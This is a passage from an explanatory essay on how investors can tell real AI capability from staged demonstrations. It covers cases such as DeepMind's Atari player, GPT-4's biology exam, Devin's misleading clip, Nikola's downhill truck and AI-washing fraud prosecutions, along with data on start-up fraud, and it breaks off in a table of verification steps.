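A company may announce a product to influence competitors rather than investors. Barry Bayus, Sanjay Jain and Ambar Rao asked whether software companies announced products too early by accident or on purpose. In *Truth or Consequences* (2001), they built a game-theory model in which an announcement can deter a competitor from developing a rival product.

A made-up example shows how this could work. Suppose a small company can spend $10 million developing a program. It will earn $16 million from it if a large competitor stays out of the market, and $4 million if the competitor delivers a similar program. If q is the chance that the competitor delivers, then

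expected earnings = $16 million − q × $12 million

The small company breaks even at q = 50%, so once its large competitor has announced a product, it will give up if it thinks the announcement is more likely than not to be true. This can happen even if the large company hasn't written any code.

Bluffing like this works only if enough announcements are honest. If large companies announced products whether or not they meant to build them, small companies would ignore the announcements. A company that gets caught also becomes less able to scare rivals next time, so bluffing is most tempting when its reputation is good and the market is valuable.

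Bayus and his colleagues compared the model with records of software announcements and releases from the 1980s and 1990s, and concluded that some companies had used vaporware deliberately to deter rivals. But nobody can tell from a release date what a company intended. Large companies also build more complicated programs, which run late for innocent reasons. The situation the former Xenix engineer described, with eight programmers and hundreds of promises, would look much the same in the data as a plan to scare off competitors.

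If AI companies do the same, the harm goes beyond the investors who pay for the demonstrated product. A fund might turn down a small company with a working assistant because a much larger one has just released a video of something better, even if the larger company never ships anything.

### Does disappointment lead to recovery?

People who defend an overhyped technology often cite the hype cycle, a curve that Jackie Fenn drew in 1995 for the technology advisory firm Gartner. In it, expectations climb after a breakthrough to a "peak of inflated expectations", then collapse into a "trough of disillusionment" when products disappoint. They recover gradually as people learn what the technology is good for, and level off as it becomes ordinary.

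Most technologies don't follow Gartner's hype cycle curve, though the internet fits it quite well. The curve is reassuring to an investor whose company has just been embarrassed, because it predicts a recovery. For *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), the venture capitalist Michael Mullany went through the charts Gartner had published since 2000. They included more than 200 technologies. Dozens appeared for only one year, and only a handful moved along the curve roughly as Gartner expected.

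The Economist reached a similar conclusion in August 2024. It estimated that perhaps a fifth of technologies go through the whole sequence, from excitement to gloom to widespread use. Others catch on without a slump. Of those that fall into the trough, it reckoned six in ten never recover. These estimates depend on how finely one divides up technologies and when one stops counting, but a product "in the trough" probably has a less than even chance of recovery.

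The curve also describes technologies, whereas investors buy shares in companies. Electric scooters became common in many cities in the late 2010s. Ninebot, a Chinese company that had bought Segway in 2015, made many of them. Kamen had sold the business by then, so his idea that people would use small electric vehicles for short trips partly came true without making his first investors rich.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

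A gadget eventually has to reach customers, who can test it on whatever they like. Humane gave up on its pin ten months after it went on sale. Magic Leap's headset and the Segway also eventually drew criticism. An AI lab that sells research, or shows its model only to chosen partners, can delay such testing for as long as investors keep funding it.

John Keely's engine, a fraud that American Heritage describes, is an extreme example of what can happen when a product has no shipping date. From 1874 he showed people a machine that seemed to run on water and started when he played a harmonica. He kept saying he needed a little more money to perfect it, and around 25 years passed before anyone discovered the high-pressure water system built into the house. An honest lab with no shipping date could raise money for just as long, and its investors would have as little to judge it by.

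But an AI service, unlike a Segway, can get much better overnight when its maker swaps in a stronger model. Less than three years after an advertisement showed Bard's mistake about the telescope, Apple chose Google's Gemini models as the basis for its own. That one advertisement was a poor guide to how good Google's AI would become.

The improvement can be large. The travel assistant that got 95% of its steps right finished only 36% of twenty-step bookings. If a new model raises it to 99% per step, it finishes

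0.99²⁰ ≈ 82%

of bookings, and the company selling the assistant may have done hardly any work. A weak demonstration is therefore less damning for an AI service than it would be for a gadget, provided that the failures come from the model. A better model couldn't have fixed the battery in Humane's pin.

"The models will improve" is an easy excuse for a company to make, but its competitors get the better models too. Rabbit and Humane each tried to sell a new device for talking to an AI assistant. The assistants got much better, as both companies had bet they would, but people could talk to them on phones they already owned, so the improvement helped Rabbit and Humane less than it helped Google and OpenAI.

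The company also has to stay in business until the assistant becomes reliable. The assistant gets 95% of steps right, and its error rate has to fall almost twentyfold, which takes a little more than four halvings. That would take about 26 months if new models halve the errors every six months, or about 17 months if they halve them every four. A company with enough money for a year and a half would fail in the first case and just make it in the second, even though its demonstration was the same in both.

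## When did an unverifiable AI demonstration turn out to be real?

DeepMind, before Google bought it, and OpenAI, in 2022, both showed private audiences software that really worked. An investor who dismissed every demonstration she couldn't check would have dismissed these too, though she would also have avoided Nate and Theranos. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, is a harder case because it published a misleading video in 2024, but its early investors have since done extremely well, at least on paper.

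### DeepMind's Atari player

DeepMind, a London company founded in 2010, built a program that learned to play Atari 2600 video games. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) reports that Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, saw a demonstration of it and "wanted in". Google bought the company in January 2014. Fortune's *For Google a leg up in the artificial intelligence arms race* (2014) put the price at $400 million to $500 million, while The Guardian first reported $400 million and then changed this to £400 million, or about $650 million.

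Page couldn't have learned much from watching the program play. In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball at a wall of bricks, and a programmer could write a few lines of code that keep the paddle under the ball. DeepMind's program was valuable because nobody had written such rules for it. It received only the picture, the score, the available moves and a signal when a game ended, and it learned by trial and error. A viewer could have confirmed this only by inspecting the code or watching the program learn a new game from scratch.

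*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) publicly described the method about five weeks before news of the sale. The team tested the same design on seven games from a collection that other researchers already used, retraining it for each game. They changed only one setting, for Space Invaders, because the program otherwise couldn't detect the lasers. The human expert they compared it with had practised each game for about two hours.

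| Game | Program's average score | Program's best single game | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 168 | 225 | 31 |
| Enduro | 470 | 661 | 368 |
| Pong | 20 | 21 | −3 |
| Beam Rider | 4,092 | 5,184 | 7,456 |
| Q*bert | 1,952 | 4,500 | 18,900 |
| Space Invaders | 581 | 1,075 | 3,690 |
| Seaquest | 1,705 | 1,740 | 28,010 |

A private audience that saw only Breakout would have thought the program played five times as well as a person, while one that saw only Seaquest would have seen it score 6% of what the person did. A film of its best game of Q*bert would have shown more than twice its usual score. Because Mnih and colleagues printed all the figures, readers could also correct their description of the program as "close to human performance" on Beam Rider, where it scored 55% as much as the human.

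A team at the University of Tartu soon tried to rebuild DeepMind's Atari system. The team's account in Robohub, *Artificial General Intelligence that plays Atari video games* (2014), called DeepMind's paper "almost the only thing we know about the company". DeepMind published an improved version of the system in *Nature* in February 2015. It beat earlier learning methods on 43 of 49 games, according to Kumaran and Hassabis's *From Pixels to Actions* (2015).

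Roderick, MacGlashan and Tellex (2017), in *Implementing the Deep Q-Network*, rebuilt DeepMind's 2015 version at Brown University and tested it on three games. Their program scored 339 on Breakout, against 401 for DeepMind's, and slightly more than DeepMind's on Pong and Seaquest. Training took about three days per game. DeepMind's published description alone would probably not have been enough to rebuild the program, because it barely mentioned some crucial details. For example, DeepMind's program treated losing one life as the end of the game during training, which taught it to avoid losing lives. The Brown team could look in DeepMind's released code for what the paper left out.

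They also found that the program's average on Breakout could fall from over 400 to around 200 after more training. DeepMind dealt with this by keeping the version that had scored best in testing. The researchers then had that version play 30 new games and reported its average from those games instead of its test score. A version that had merely been lucky in testing would have done worse in the new games.

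The program was real, but playing old video games didn't by itself justify a price of $650 million. Google may mainly have been buying the researchers. It had already won an auction to hire the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students for $44 million, and Facebook was also trying to buy DeepMind. David Silver, who later founded Ineffable Intelligence, co-wrote the paper. In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players at the board game Go. Most researchers had thought this was still ten years away, and nobody could have confidently predicted it from watching the earlier program play Breakout.

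### Sixty biology questions

In 2022, Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, doubted that large language models, which learn from large amounts of text, could think critically. He challenged OpenAI to build one that could pass the Advanced Placement biology exam, which American high school students take for university credit. The model had to answer questions it hadn't been specifically trained for. In *The Age of AI has Begun*, Gates recalls expecting this to take OpenAI two or three years.

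OpenAI came back within months with GPT-4, which it had not yet released. The model answered 59 of 60 multiple-choice questions correctly, wrote answers to six open-ended ones and earned a 5, the highest mark.

Accounts of the meeting differ. Gates places it in September and says that an outside expert scored the test. Metz and colleagues date it to 24 August and say that Chelsea Voss, an OpenAI researcher who had won a medal in an international biology contest while at school, graded the answers. Business Insider, reporting on Gates's podcast, also gives August. Voss may have marked the multiple-choice answers that evening and somebody else the written ones. Who marked the multiple-choice part hardly matters, since anyone with an answer key would get the same total. Written answers require judgement, so an outside marker makes that part of the result more trustworthy.

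Gates had chosen the exam, and 60 questions provide far more evidence than one booked flight. If the questions were a fair sample, a score of 59 out of 60 suggests the model would get at least 91% of similar questions right. The main weakness was that OpenAI knew months in advance which exam to expect. A model trained on a large part of the internet might also have seen some of the questions, or close copies of them, and answered from memory.

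OpenAI later addressed some of this in its March 2023 technical report, which described checking exams for questions that had appeared in the training data and again reported a 5 in biology for GPT-4. GPT-3.5, the weaker model behind the first version of ChatGPT, scored a 4. Passing the exam was therefore less of a leap than it must have seemed in Gates's house, and he was astonished partly because he had expected so little.

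The guests also asked GPT-4 what to say to a father with a sick child. Gates thought its answer was probably better than most people in the room would have given. The question has no answer key, but OpenAI probably hadn't rehearsed it.

It's hard to tell how much the evening influenced Microsoft, which had already put $3 billion into OpenAI. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended, and by October the company was adding the technology to its products. In January 2023 it announced a further investment, which Konrad calls a "multiyear, multibillion" dollar deal. ChatGPT had been public for two months by then, so Microsoft had much more evidence than the biology exam.

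OpenAI released GPT-4 to the public on 14 March 2023, less than seven months after the private showing. Outsiders couldn't rebuild it as the Brown team had rebuilt the Atari player, because training it cost far too much, but they could ask it their own questions.

### Devin's misleading clip and large revenue

Cognition introduced Devin in March 2024 as the first AI software engineer. It released several videos and a score on SWE-bench, a benchmark made from real problems reported in open-source software. A program solves a problem if its fix passes the project's own tests. Devin solved 79 of 570 problems, or 13.9%, while the best previous result without human help was about 2%.

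Cognition ran the test itself, but the problems were public and it published Devin's fixes for others to examine. A few weeks later, the Princeton researchers behind SWE-bench released a free coding agent that solved about 12%, which made Cognition's figure easier to believe.

In one of the videos, Cognition claimed to show Devin earning money on Upwork, a website for freelance work. In April 2024, Carl Brown, an experienced programmer who runs the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs, compared the video with the original job. The client had asked for instructions for running an image-recognition model on Amazon's cloud service. Cognition had given Devin a different request, and Devin didn't produce the instructions. Some of the errors Devin fixed were in files it had written itself. Brown did the job in a little over half an hour, while the times visible in the video suggested that Devin had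 taken many hours. He found the software impressive but objected to Cognition's claims about it.

That same month, Cognition reportedly raised $175 million at a $2 billion valuation, up from about $350 million earlier in the year.

Devin went on general sale in December 2024 for $500 a month. In January 2025, three researchers at the AI lab Answer.AI published the results of a month's use. Out of 20 tasks, Devin completed three and failed 14, and the other three were inconclusive. The researchers couldn't predict which tasks Devin would complete. It sometimes spent days on approaches that could never have succeeded instead of giving up.

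Three out of 20 is 15%, close to the 13.9% that Cognition had published ten months earlier. The match is partly luck, since the tasks were different, Devin had changed and 20 is a small number. Still, someone who had ignored the videos and taken the benchmark score literally would have had a fairly accurate picture of the product. In ten attempts, a program that succeeds 13.9% of the time has a 78% chance of producing at least one success to film.

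Customers began paying for Devin anyway. Sacra's *Cognition* gives Devin's annualised revenue (roughly a recent month's sales times twelve) as $1 million in September 2024 and $73 million in June 2025. Cognition then bought Windsurf, another maker of coding tools, so not all its later growth came from Devin. The table combines these figures with others from SiliconANGLE's *Vibe coding startup Cognition more than doubles valuation in new $1B+ round* (2026), Cognition's *Do it all with Devin* (2026) and the company's announcement of its latest funding round (2026).

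| Date | Annualised revenue | Valuation | Valuation ÷ revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Devin not yet on general sale | $2 billion | – |
| September 2025 | $73 million in June, without Windsurf | About $10 billion | – |
| May 2026 | $492 million | $26 billion | 53 |
| September 2026 | Almost $900 million | $48 billion | About 53 |
| December 2026 | Over $1.4 billion | $78 billion | Up to 56 |

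Cognition's valuation rose in line with its revenue between May and September, according to Dina (2026) in *Cognition hit $48bn without paying a higher multiple*. Investors weren't paying more for each dollar of sales, as they would have been if excitement alone had pushed up the price. But 53 times revenue is already very high compared with Fenwick's average of 20 for AI companies a year earlier. The price makes sense only if Cognition keeps growing fast, and The Information's *Inside Cognition's Booming Growth, High Cash Burn* reports that it spends heavily to do so.

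Revenue is better evidence about Devin than any of Cognition's videos, because paying customers give it their own tasks and can cancel if it fails. The endorsements in the December announcement are weaker evidence, since the company chose them. In one, an engineer calls a productivity gain of 10 to 15 times "a lower bound". Cognition also reports that customers were accepting 95% more of Devin's code changes each day than in September. The number of accepted changes could rise even if Devin's success rate fell, as long as usage grew enough.

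Before dilution, an early investor's stake bought at the $2 billion valuation would be worth 39 times as much on paper at $78 billion. The three funding rounds of 2026 diluted earlier shareholders by about 11%, so the multiple is at most 35.

Brown was still right about the video. A company that hired Devin in 2024 because of the Upwork clip would have got a tool that failed most of its tasks. The product that now brings in $1.4 billion a year is very different from the one in the clip. Much of the improvement probably came from better underlying AI models, which Cognition could expect but not control.

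Nor did Brown's criticism show that the investors were making a mistake. Suppose an investor in April 2024 thought that Cognition would either reach $78 billion or become worthless. With a possible gain of 35 times, she would break even if the chance of success was

1 ÷ 35 ≈ 3%

Learning that the clip was exaggerated should have greatly lowered her estimate of how well Devin worked that spring. But it would have made the investment a bad bet only if it also lowered the chance of eventual success below 3%. It might reasonably have done that if she decided that a company willing to exaggerate in one video was probably hiding other problems. Cognition's success doesn't prove that the chance was above 3%, because unlikely bets sometimes pay off.

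### How many private demos led nowhere?

DeepMind, GPT-4 and Devin are famous because of what happened later, and so is Theranos. Gates writes that he has seen two demonstrations that struck him as revolutionary. The first was a graphical interface with windows and icons, which he saw in 1980, and the second was GPT-4. Both changed the industry, but he has surely watched hundreds of demos, and people forget the impressive ones that came to nothing.

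Suppose companies hold 1,000 closed-door demos. Fifty lead to successful products, ten turn out to be frauds and 940 lead nowhere. Journalists write about 40 of the successes, eight of the frauds and 12 of the rest. Two-thirds of the 60 cases the public knows about are then successes, compared with 5% of all the demos. Frauds make up 13% of the known cases but only 1% of all the demos. An optimist and a sceptic can both find plenty of examples, and neither would notice if the number of demos that led nowhere doubled.

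Nobody has published a count of how often unverifiable AI demonstrations turned out to be real. Such a count would matter because an investor needs a starting estimate before she can interpret a successful test. In the earlier example, one success on a task she chose herself raised her estimate from 20% to 54%. If she starts from 5%, the same success raises it to only 20%.

Failure rates exist for some products that companies announced in public. More than 60% of the companies that announced notebook computers at Comdex in 1990 failed to deliver one. The management researcher Ethan Mollick surveyed nearly 50,000 Kickstarter backers in 2015 and estimated that only 9% of funded projects failed to deliver their rewards. The rates differ so much because the companies and projects promised very different things. Many Kickstarter projects are board games or music albums, which people already know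 how to make. Neither rate is a good substitute for the missing rate for AI demonstrations.

Research on start-ups comes only a little closer. Hu and Ma followed companies after their founders' pitches, but measured how lively the founders were and not whether a product worked. In *Entrepreneurial Uncertainty and Expert Evaluation* (2020), Erin Scott, Pian Shu and Roman Lubynsky studied new ventures in a mentoring programme at MIT. Experienced mentors read short written summaries, and the ventures that appealed to them were more likely to reach the market later, though only in research-heavy fields such as medical devices. This suggests that experts can sometimes recognise a good technical idea without seeing a demonstration. A study of demos would have to test whether watching one made experts' predictions better or worse.

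Venture funds could produce the missing figure. A fund would need to record every demonstration it saw, including those by companies it turned down, along with who chose the task and whether the product worked for customers three years later. If ten of 200 demonstrations led to working products, the fund could put the true rate at roughly 2% to 9%. The estimate would apply only to the kinds of companies that approach that fund, but it would be a much better starting point than a list of famous cases.

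## When is a staged demonstration fraud, and how often is it punished?

Most demonstrations that lead nowhere are legal. A company can choose an easy task, show its best take, raise $50 million and fail, and its investors may have no case if it never misled them. Staging becomes fraud when the company deceives investors about something important. American courts have handled most of the well-known cases, so American law is the best guide to this distinction.

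### What the accuser has to prove

An investor who sues under the main federal rule against securities fraud has to prove roughly five things:

1. Somebody made a false or misleading statement in connection with the sale of shares.
2. The statement was "material", which means that a reasonable investor would probably have considered it important.
3. Whoever made it knew it was misleading, or was reckless about whether it was.
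4. The investor relied on it.
5. She lost money because of it.

Neither the SEC, which brings civil cases, nor federal prosecutors, who bring criminal ones, must prove that anybody relied on the statement or lost money. For some charges over the sale of shares, the SEC can also win by proving carelessness instead of intent, but prosecutors must prove intent beyond a reasonable doubt. In June 2026, the Supreme Court decided unanimously that the SEC can make defendants hand over their profits without proving that investors lost money, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2026).

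The firm managing the DeVos family's money invested in Theranos without hiring medical experts, but that was no defence for Elizabeth Holmes in her criminal case. Skipping an easy test can still weaken an investor's own lawsuit, because she may have to explain why she relied on the demonstration without testing it.

The rules against fraud also cover private companies, as Mary Jo White, then head of the SEC, told start-ups in a 2016 speech quoted in *Venture Fraud* (Dyck, Fang and colleagues, 2026). But suing a private company is harder. People who bought a listed share can argue that a lie distorted the market price they all paid, so they don't each have to show that they heard it. Theranos's investors couldn't use that argument because its shares didn't trade on an efficient market. Some start-ups' contracts also send disputes to private arbitration. *Venture Fraud* describes one case in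 which a court sent the dispute to arbitration without deciding whether the fraud claims were true.

An SEC rule forbids companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop people from reporting suspected violations to the SEC. Someone who signs one to see a closed-door demo can therefore still report it, but they have to suspect a violation first.

### Forecasts, praise and half-truths

A robot company might tell investors three things about its product:

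- "It will fold any shirt by next year." This is a forecast. It can be fraudulent if the speaker doesn't believe it, or knows facts that make it absurd, but an honest forecast that turns out wrong isn't a lie.
- "It's the most exciting robot in the world." Courts call this puffery, and assume that a reasonable investor ignores it.
- "It folds 93% of shirts without human help." This is a statement of present fact, which somebody can compare with the company's records.

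The founder of Nate allegedly made a claim like the third when he gave investors an automation rate. If he had said only that AI would transform shopping, prosecutors would have had a much weaker case.

Half-truths are harder to judge. Companies generally don't have to tell investors everything, and in 2024 the Supreme Court held that silence alone doesn't violate the part of the main anti-fraud rule that covers misleading statements. Leaving out a fact violates it if that makes something the company said misleading. The court compared a child who doesn't tell his parents that he ate a whole cake with one who tells them he had dessert.

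A company might film ten attempts by a robot that successfully folds 30% of shirts. If it shows a successful take and calls it the best of ten, it has misled nobody. If it says "our robot folds shirts", a jury might have to decide whether viewers would think the robot usually succeeds. The company would be in much more trouble if an investor asked for the success rate and the founder responded by playing the clip.

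Some false displays are probably too minor to count as fraud. At the iPhone's launch, the phone on stage showed full signal regardless of its actual reception. An Apple shareholder would have struggled to show that this affected the company's value, or that she lost money because of it, since a working phone went on sale less than six months later.

### The truck that rolled downhill

Nikola planned to build trucks that ran on batteries and hydrogen. Its founder, Trevor Milton, unveiled the first prototype, the Nikola One, in December 2016. In early 2018 he had a video posted on social media that showed the truck moving along a road, apparently at high speed, when it was in fact rolling downhill. Mondaq's *SEC Imposes $125 Million Civil Penalty on Nikola for Alleged Material Misstatements* quotes the SEC as saying that the truck "could not run under its own power" at its unveiling or at any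 time afterwards.

The video had no narration. The accompanying tweet said "Behold, the Nikola One in motion" and promised pre-production trucks for testing in 2019. Nikola later pointed out that it had never claimed the truck was moving under its own power. This argument is reasonable if the tweet is read literally, because the truck was in motion and the 2019 date was a forecast. The footage was genuine, but it misled people because Nikola left out the slope and the fact that the truck couldn't drive. Nearly every viewer would have concluded that it could, since companies usually show a new truck moving to demonstrate that it drives.

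The words "hydrogen electric" appeared on the side of a vehicle powered by natural gas, according to Courthouse News, so at least one detail was worse than an omission.

Hindenburg Research, a firm that bet against companies' shares and published its reasons, exposed the video in September 2020. Nikola had gone public three months earlier by merging with a listed shell company. Within days of listing, its market value reached roughly $30 billion, briefly more than Ford's, although it had yet to sell a truck. In its complaint against Milton, the SEC (2021) described Nikola as an early-stage company with a novel idea and unproven technology. People might still have invested had they known this, but presumably at a much lower price.

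In December 2021, Nikola agreed to pay $125 million to settle fraud charges without admitting or denying the SEC's findings, according to the SEC's *Nikola Corporation to Pay $125 Million to Resolve Fraud Charges* (2021). The SEC set up a fund to distribute the money to harmed investors. But a company's shareholders bear the cost of its penalties, and some of Nikola's shareholders were people it had misled.

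A jury convicted Milton in October 2022 of one count of securities fraud and two of wire fraud, and acquitted him of a second securities charge. The case also covered his claims about orders, hydrogen production and other matters, so the verdict doesn't show whether the video alone would have been enough to convict him. CCJ's *Trump pardons Nikola founder, convicted felon Trevor Milton* gives his sentence as four years in prison and a $1 million fine. He stayed free while he appealed.

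Prosecutors also wanted Milton to pay investors $660 million (Reinhard and Schaffer, 2025, *Trump’s pardons wipe out payments to defrauded victims*). President Trump pardoned him in March 2025, before Milton had to pay any of it. CCJ reports that Milton and his wife had given $1.8 million to a pro-Trump political committee less than a month before the election, and that Trump said Milton's support had played a role in his decision. That September the SEC (2025) permanently dropped its own case, saying only that it was exercising its discretion.

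So Milton served no prison time and owed investors no restitution. The $125 million from Nikola would cover about 19% of what prosecutors thought investors should get. Nikola filed for bankruptcy in February 2025, after delivering some working hydrogen trucks. Those trucks were no defence, because a statement has to be true when the company makes it.

### AI companies accused of inventing customers

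Nikola faked a capability. Many of the AI cases depend at least as much on made-up business figures.

Kubient sold software called KAI that was supposed to detect when programs, rather than people, were viewing online adverts. When it sold shares to the public, the company said that KAI had processed hundreds of millions of rows of data and prevented about 300% more fraud than competing products. Quinn Emanuel quotes the SEC's allegation that KAI had analysed "no actual data". Kubient had also recorded about $1.3 million in fake revenue for this supposed work. It raised more than $33 million in two share offerings in 2020. Its former chief executive, Paul Roberts, pleaded guilty and was sentenced to a year and a day in prison.

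Joonko said it used AI to match job candidates with employers. The SEC and federal prosecutors charged its founder, Ilit Raz, on the same day in June 2024. According to Rhinesmith, Marcus and Schaedler, in *AI Washing Enforcement Continues, Highlighting Risks to Companies and Investors*, the SEC challenged her statements about the technology, including a claim that it used "seven different AI algorithms", as well as customer testimonials she had allegedly fabricated. The prosecutors, who didn't mention any specific AI claim, accused her of raising about $27 million by lying about revenue and customers, using a forged bank statement and fictitious purchase orders.

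AllHere Education made AI software for schools and won a contract worth up to $6 million to build a chatbot for Los Angeles. The Department of Justice charged its founder, Joanna Smith-Griffin, with securities fraud, wire fraud and aggravated identity theft (*CEO Of Artificial Intelligence Startup Company Charged With Defrauding Investors*, 2024). Prosecutors allege that she told investors AllHere had earned about $3.7 million in 2020, when it had earned about $11,000. An investor could have watched an honest demonstration of the chatbot without discovering the alleged lie about revenue.

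iLearningEngines, which sold AI for training and automation, was much larger. Shortly after its shares began trading on Nasdaq in April 2024, it reported revenue of about $421 million for 2023. Debevoise's *DOJ Signals AI Prosecution Priorities with Charges Against AI Technology Company Executives* (2026) explains that prosecutors think at least 90% of this was fabricated, which would leave no more than about $42 million. They charged the former chief executive, Harish Chidambaran, and the former finance chief, Farhan Naqvi, in April 2026. By then the company had gone bankrupt and into liquidation, owing more than $50 million.

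Prosecutors say the company sent investors' and lenders' money to sham customers, which sent it back as payment. Suppose a company pays $10 million to a friend's firm for "services", and the firm then uses the money to buy the company's software. The company's bank statement shows a real payment from a customer. If the same $10 million goes round five times, the company can report $50 million in sales. Bank statements would reassure an investor unless she also asked where the customers got their money.

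Dyck and colleagues found a similar emphasis across start-ups in general. Of the SEC's cases, 70% involved misrepresented finances and 24% misrepresented products (a case could involve both). These figures don't show how often founders tell each kind of lie, because financial lies can be easier to prove. Prosecutors can show a jury a forged bank statement, but they might need weeks of expert testimony to establish how much of a product's work AI did. Authorities with limited staff may therefore not pursue many faked demonstrations, or may charge the founders with financial fraud instead.

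The lies may also grow over time. Schneier's blog post *Criminal Deception in Silicon Valley* (2026) shares the abstract of a study of founders prosecuted for fraud between 2000 and 2023. The researchers found that founders used more elaborate deception as the gap widened between what audiences expected and how the business was doing. A founder might tidy up a demonstration, raise money on the expectations it creates, and later invent sales to meet them.

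### Did 700 engineers pose as Builder.ai's AI?

Builder.ai was a London company that sold custom apps and had an AI assistant, Natasha, to help customers plan them. It raised more than $450 million from investors including Microsoft and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, and collapsed in May 2025. A post on X then claimed that its AI had really been 700 engineers in India, and news sites around the world repeated the claim.

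The evidence for inflated revenue is much stronger. Bloomberg reported in 2025 that Builder.ai had cut its 2023 sales figure from $180 million to about $45 million, and its 2024 estimate from $220 million to about $55 million. The company might attribute the 2024 error to an optimistic forecast, but the 2023 figure described a year that had already ended. Bloomberg's sources also alleged that Builder.ai and an Indian company, VerSe Innovation, had billed each other for similar amounts to make sales look higher, which VerSe denied.

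Former engineers disputed the story about the 700 when they spoke to The Pragmatic Engineer, a software newsletter, that June. They said the company had built real AI tools on top of commercial language models, and that human developers, many of them contractors, wrote customers' apps. Customers waited weeks or months for an app and knew developers were working on it, so the company didn't need anybody to impersonate software. A hidden engineer also couldn't produce pages of code within seconds, as a language model does.

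The former staff had reason to defend their own work, and Builder.ai had exaggerated before. In 2019, the Wall Street Journal reported that human engineers did most of the work that the company, then called Engineer.ai, attributed to AI. That report supports an accusation of AI washing. The claim that 700 people secretly pretended to be Natasha is a different and much stronger accusation, and it started with a social media post.

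### How common is fraud among start-ups?

The best count comes from Dyck and colleagues, whose latest revision covers 654 American start-ups with venture funding. The details here come from their first version, from February 2026, which covered 614. They searched government cases, shareholder lawsuits and news reports for start-ups founded since 2000 that were accused of fraud, or whose founders were. Of these cases, 102 were dismissed lawsuits or allegations in the press. Many of the others ended in settlements, often without an admission, so the count includes fraud that was alleged but never proven.

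Among start-ups that had raised at least $10 million, 1.85% were accused of fraud. The share that allegedly committed fraud in a given year rose from 0.11% in 2003 to 0.67% in 2021. Over the same period, the rate fell among companies owned by private equity funds and was flat or falling among listed companies, which makes stricter enforcement a less likely explanation for the rise among start-ups.

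Dyck and colleagues compared fraud at venture-backed and other companies, using a sample of 4,094 that had recently listed their shares, because listing exposes them all to similar scrutiny. Within two years of listing, 8.6% of the venture-backed companies faced a fraud class action that courts didn't dismiss, compared with 3.4% of the others. The gap was 4.4 percentage points after the researchers adjusted for industry, year, size and growth. It comes mainly from 2013 onwards, when founders were gaining power over their investors.

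Start-ups whose founders controlled the board were 88% more likely to begin committing fraud, but fraud was rare in both groups. Founders controlled about half the boards in the data, and fraud began in about 6.7 out of every 10,000 company-years. Together, these figures imply about nine new frauds a year per 10,000 founder-controlled start-ups, compared with about five per 10,000 others. Founder control is therefore poor evidence that a particular founder is dishonest. The result does suggest that investors increase the risk of fraud when they give up control of the board, and it held in comparisons of the same company at different times.

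Founders' education, gender and age didn't predict fraud once the researchers accounted for control and ownership. This is a problem for investors who mainly judge the team, because they couldn't use a founder's impressive degree to judge her honesty.

Fraud was also more common in companies with more investors. For a typical company, which had about four investors, one more was associated with an 8.4% higher chance of fraud. This fits the idea that investors leave the checking to each other. In a summary for ECGI, a corporate governance institute, the researchers write that monitoring becomes "everyone's job and no one's job". But each extra investor is also another person who might sue, so some of the difference may arise because fraud is exposed more often there.

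Companies that raised their first venture money in a hot market, when investors were paying high prices across an industry, were more likely to be accused of fraud later. A market one standard deviation hotter was associated with a 27% higher fraud rate. To isolate cause and effect, the researchers tried using money flowing into buyout funds, which tends to rise and fall with venture money but shouldn't directly affect start-ups' honesty. This put the increase at 139%. The two estimates are so far apart that the size of the effect is very uncertain. Some of the increase may also reflect more lawsuits rather than more fraud, because people who invest at high prices have more to lose.

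If hot markets lead to more fraud, the AI boom should produce a lot of it. Fraud rates have tended to rise and fall two or three years after valuations do. Accusations come later still, because the frauds in the SEC's cases had lasted more than two years on average.

Nobody knows how many frauds are missing from the data. An earlier study by Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales estimated that only about a third of frauds at listed companies come to light. If the same were true of start-ups, the 1.85% would become about 5.6%. The real share could be higher, because private companies publish less and outsiders can't easily profit by exposing them. Hindenburg, which also published the report that brought down iLearningEngines, could make money when a listed company's shares fell, but it is hard to bet against a start-up whose shares don't trade. The real share could also be lower, because some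 of the accused companies in the data were probably innocent.

### What happens to the founders, and to the funds they deceived

Few founders go to prison. Dyck and colleagues counted 77 criminal cases that the Department of Justice had won, and 42% of these led to prison sentences, averaging more than seven years. That is about 32 cases. The SEC's 124 cases add perhaps four more, some of which may be duplicates:

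share of cases with a prison sentence ≈ 32 to 36 ÷ 614 ≈ 5% to 6%

The true figure may be a little higher, since court records for many other cases don't list punishments consistently. The SEC used other punishments. It fined people in 61% of its cases and banned them, for example from running a listed company, in 57%.

Investors could punish dishonest founders themselves by refusing to fund them again. Dyck and colleagues tested whether they do by pairing each accused founder with one who had never been accused but was similar in experience, industry, education, gender and age. Over the next six years, the accused founders started about as many new venture-backed companies as the others (0.017 more each, compared with a career average of 1.3).

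The researchers' data show that an accusation of fraud rarely ends a founder's career, which is a narrower finding than their conclusion that the venture market doesn't discipline fraudulent founders. The data include founders whose cases courts dismissed or whose companies settled, and an investor might reasonably forgive either, so the data don't show that people convicted of fraud raise money as easily as anybody else.

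Venture investors seem to become more cautious after being deceived. Lyu and Shen (2023), in *Once Bitten, Twice Shy*, began with 621 start-ups that the SEC or the Department of Justice had accused of scams. They could find venture investors for only 81, which suggests that most such companies take money from other people. Those 81 had deceived 217 venture investors. After a scam came out, these investors put about 4.5% less into new companies than similar investors who hadn't been deceived, and most of the drop was in the scam's industry. They also screened and monitored companies more carefully.

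Both findings can be true. A fund that has lost money to one founder may check the next one thoroughly, while the first founder raises money from a fund that has never met her. Lyu and Shen cite earlier research that found venture investors learn only from their own past investments. If so, each fund has to be deceived before it becomes careful, and in a boom many funds are new.

Lyu and Shen found that the deceived funds also took longer to raise money over the following seven years, and raised less. They describe a study by Mahendiran and Conti of start-ups whose technology resembled that of a company caught in a scandal. Those start-ups had done nothing wrong, but they found it harder to get funding after the news broke, and raised less when they did.

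## How can an investor tell real capability from a show?

An investor can test most AI products for a tiny fraction of what she plans to invest. The table lists the steps roughly from cheapest to most expensive, so she can stop as soon as she knows enough to decide. The costs are rough guesses for a stake of about $20 million.

| Step | Rough cost | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
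| 1. Turn the claim into numbers | An hour or two | Vague or shifting promises | A precise lie |
| 2. Bring fresh tasks | A day and a few hundred dollars | Rehearsed tasks and memorised answers | Hidden workers |
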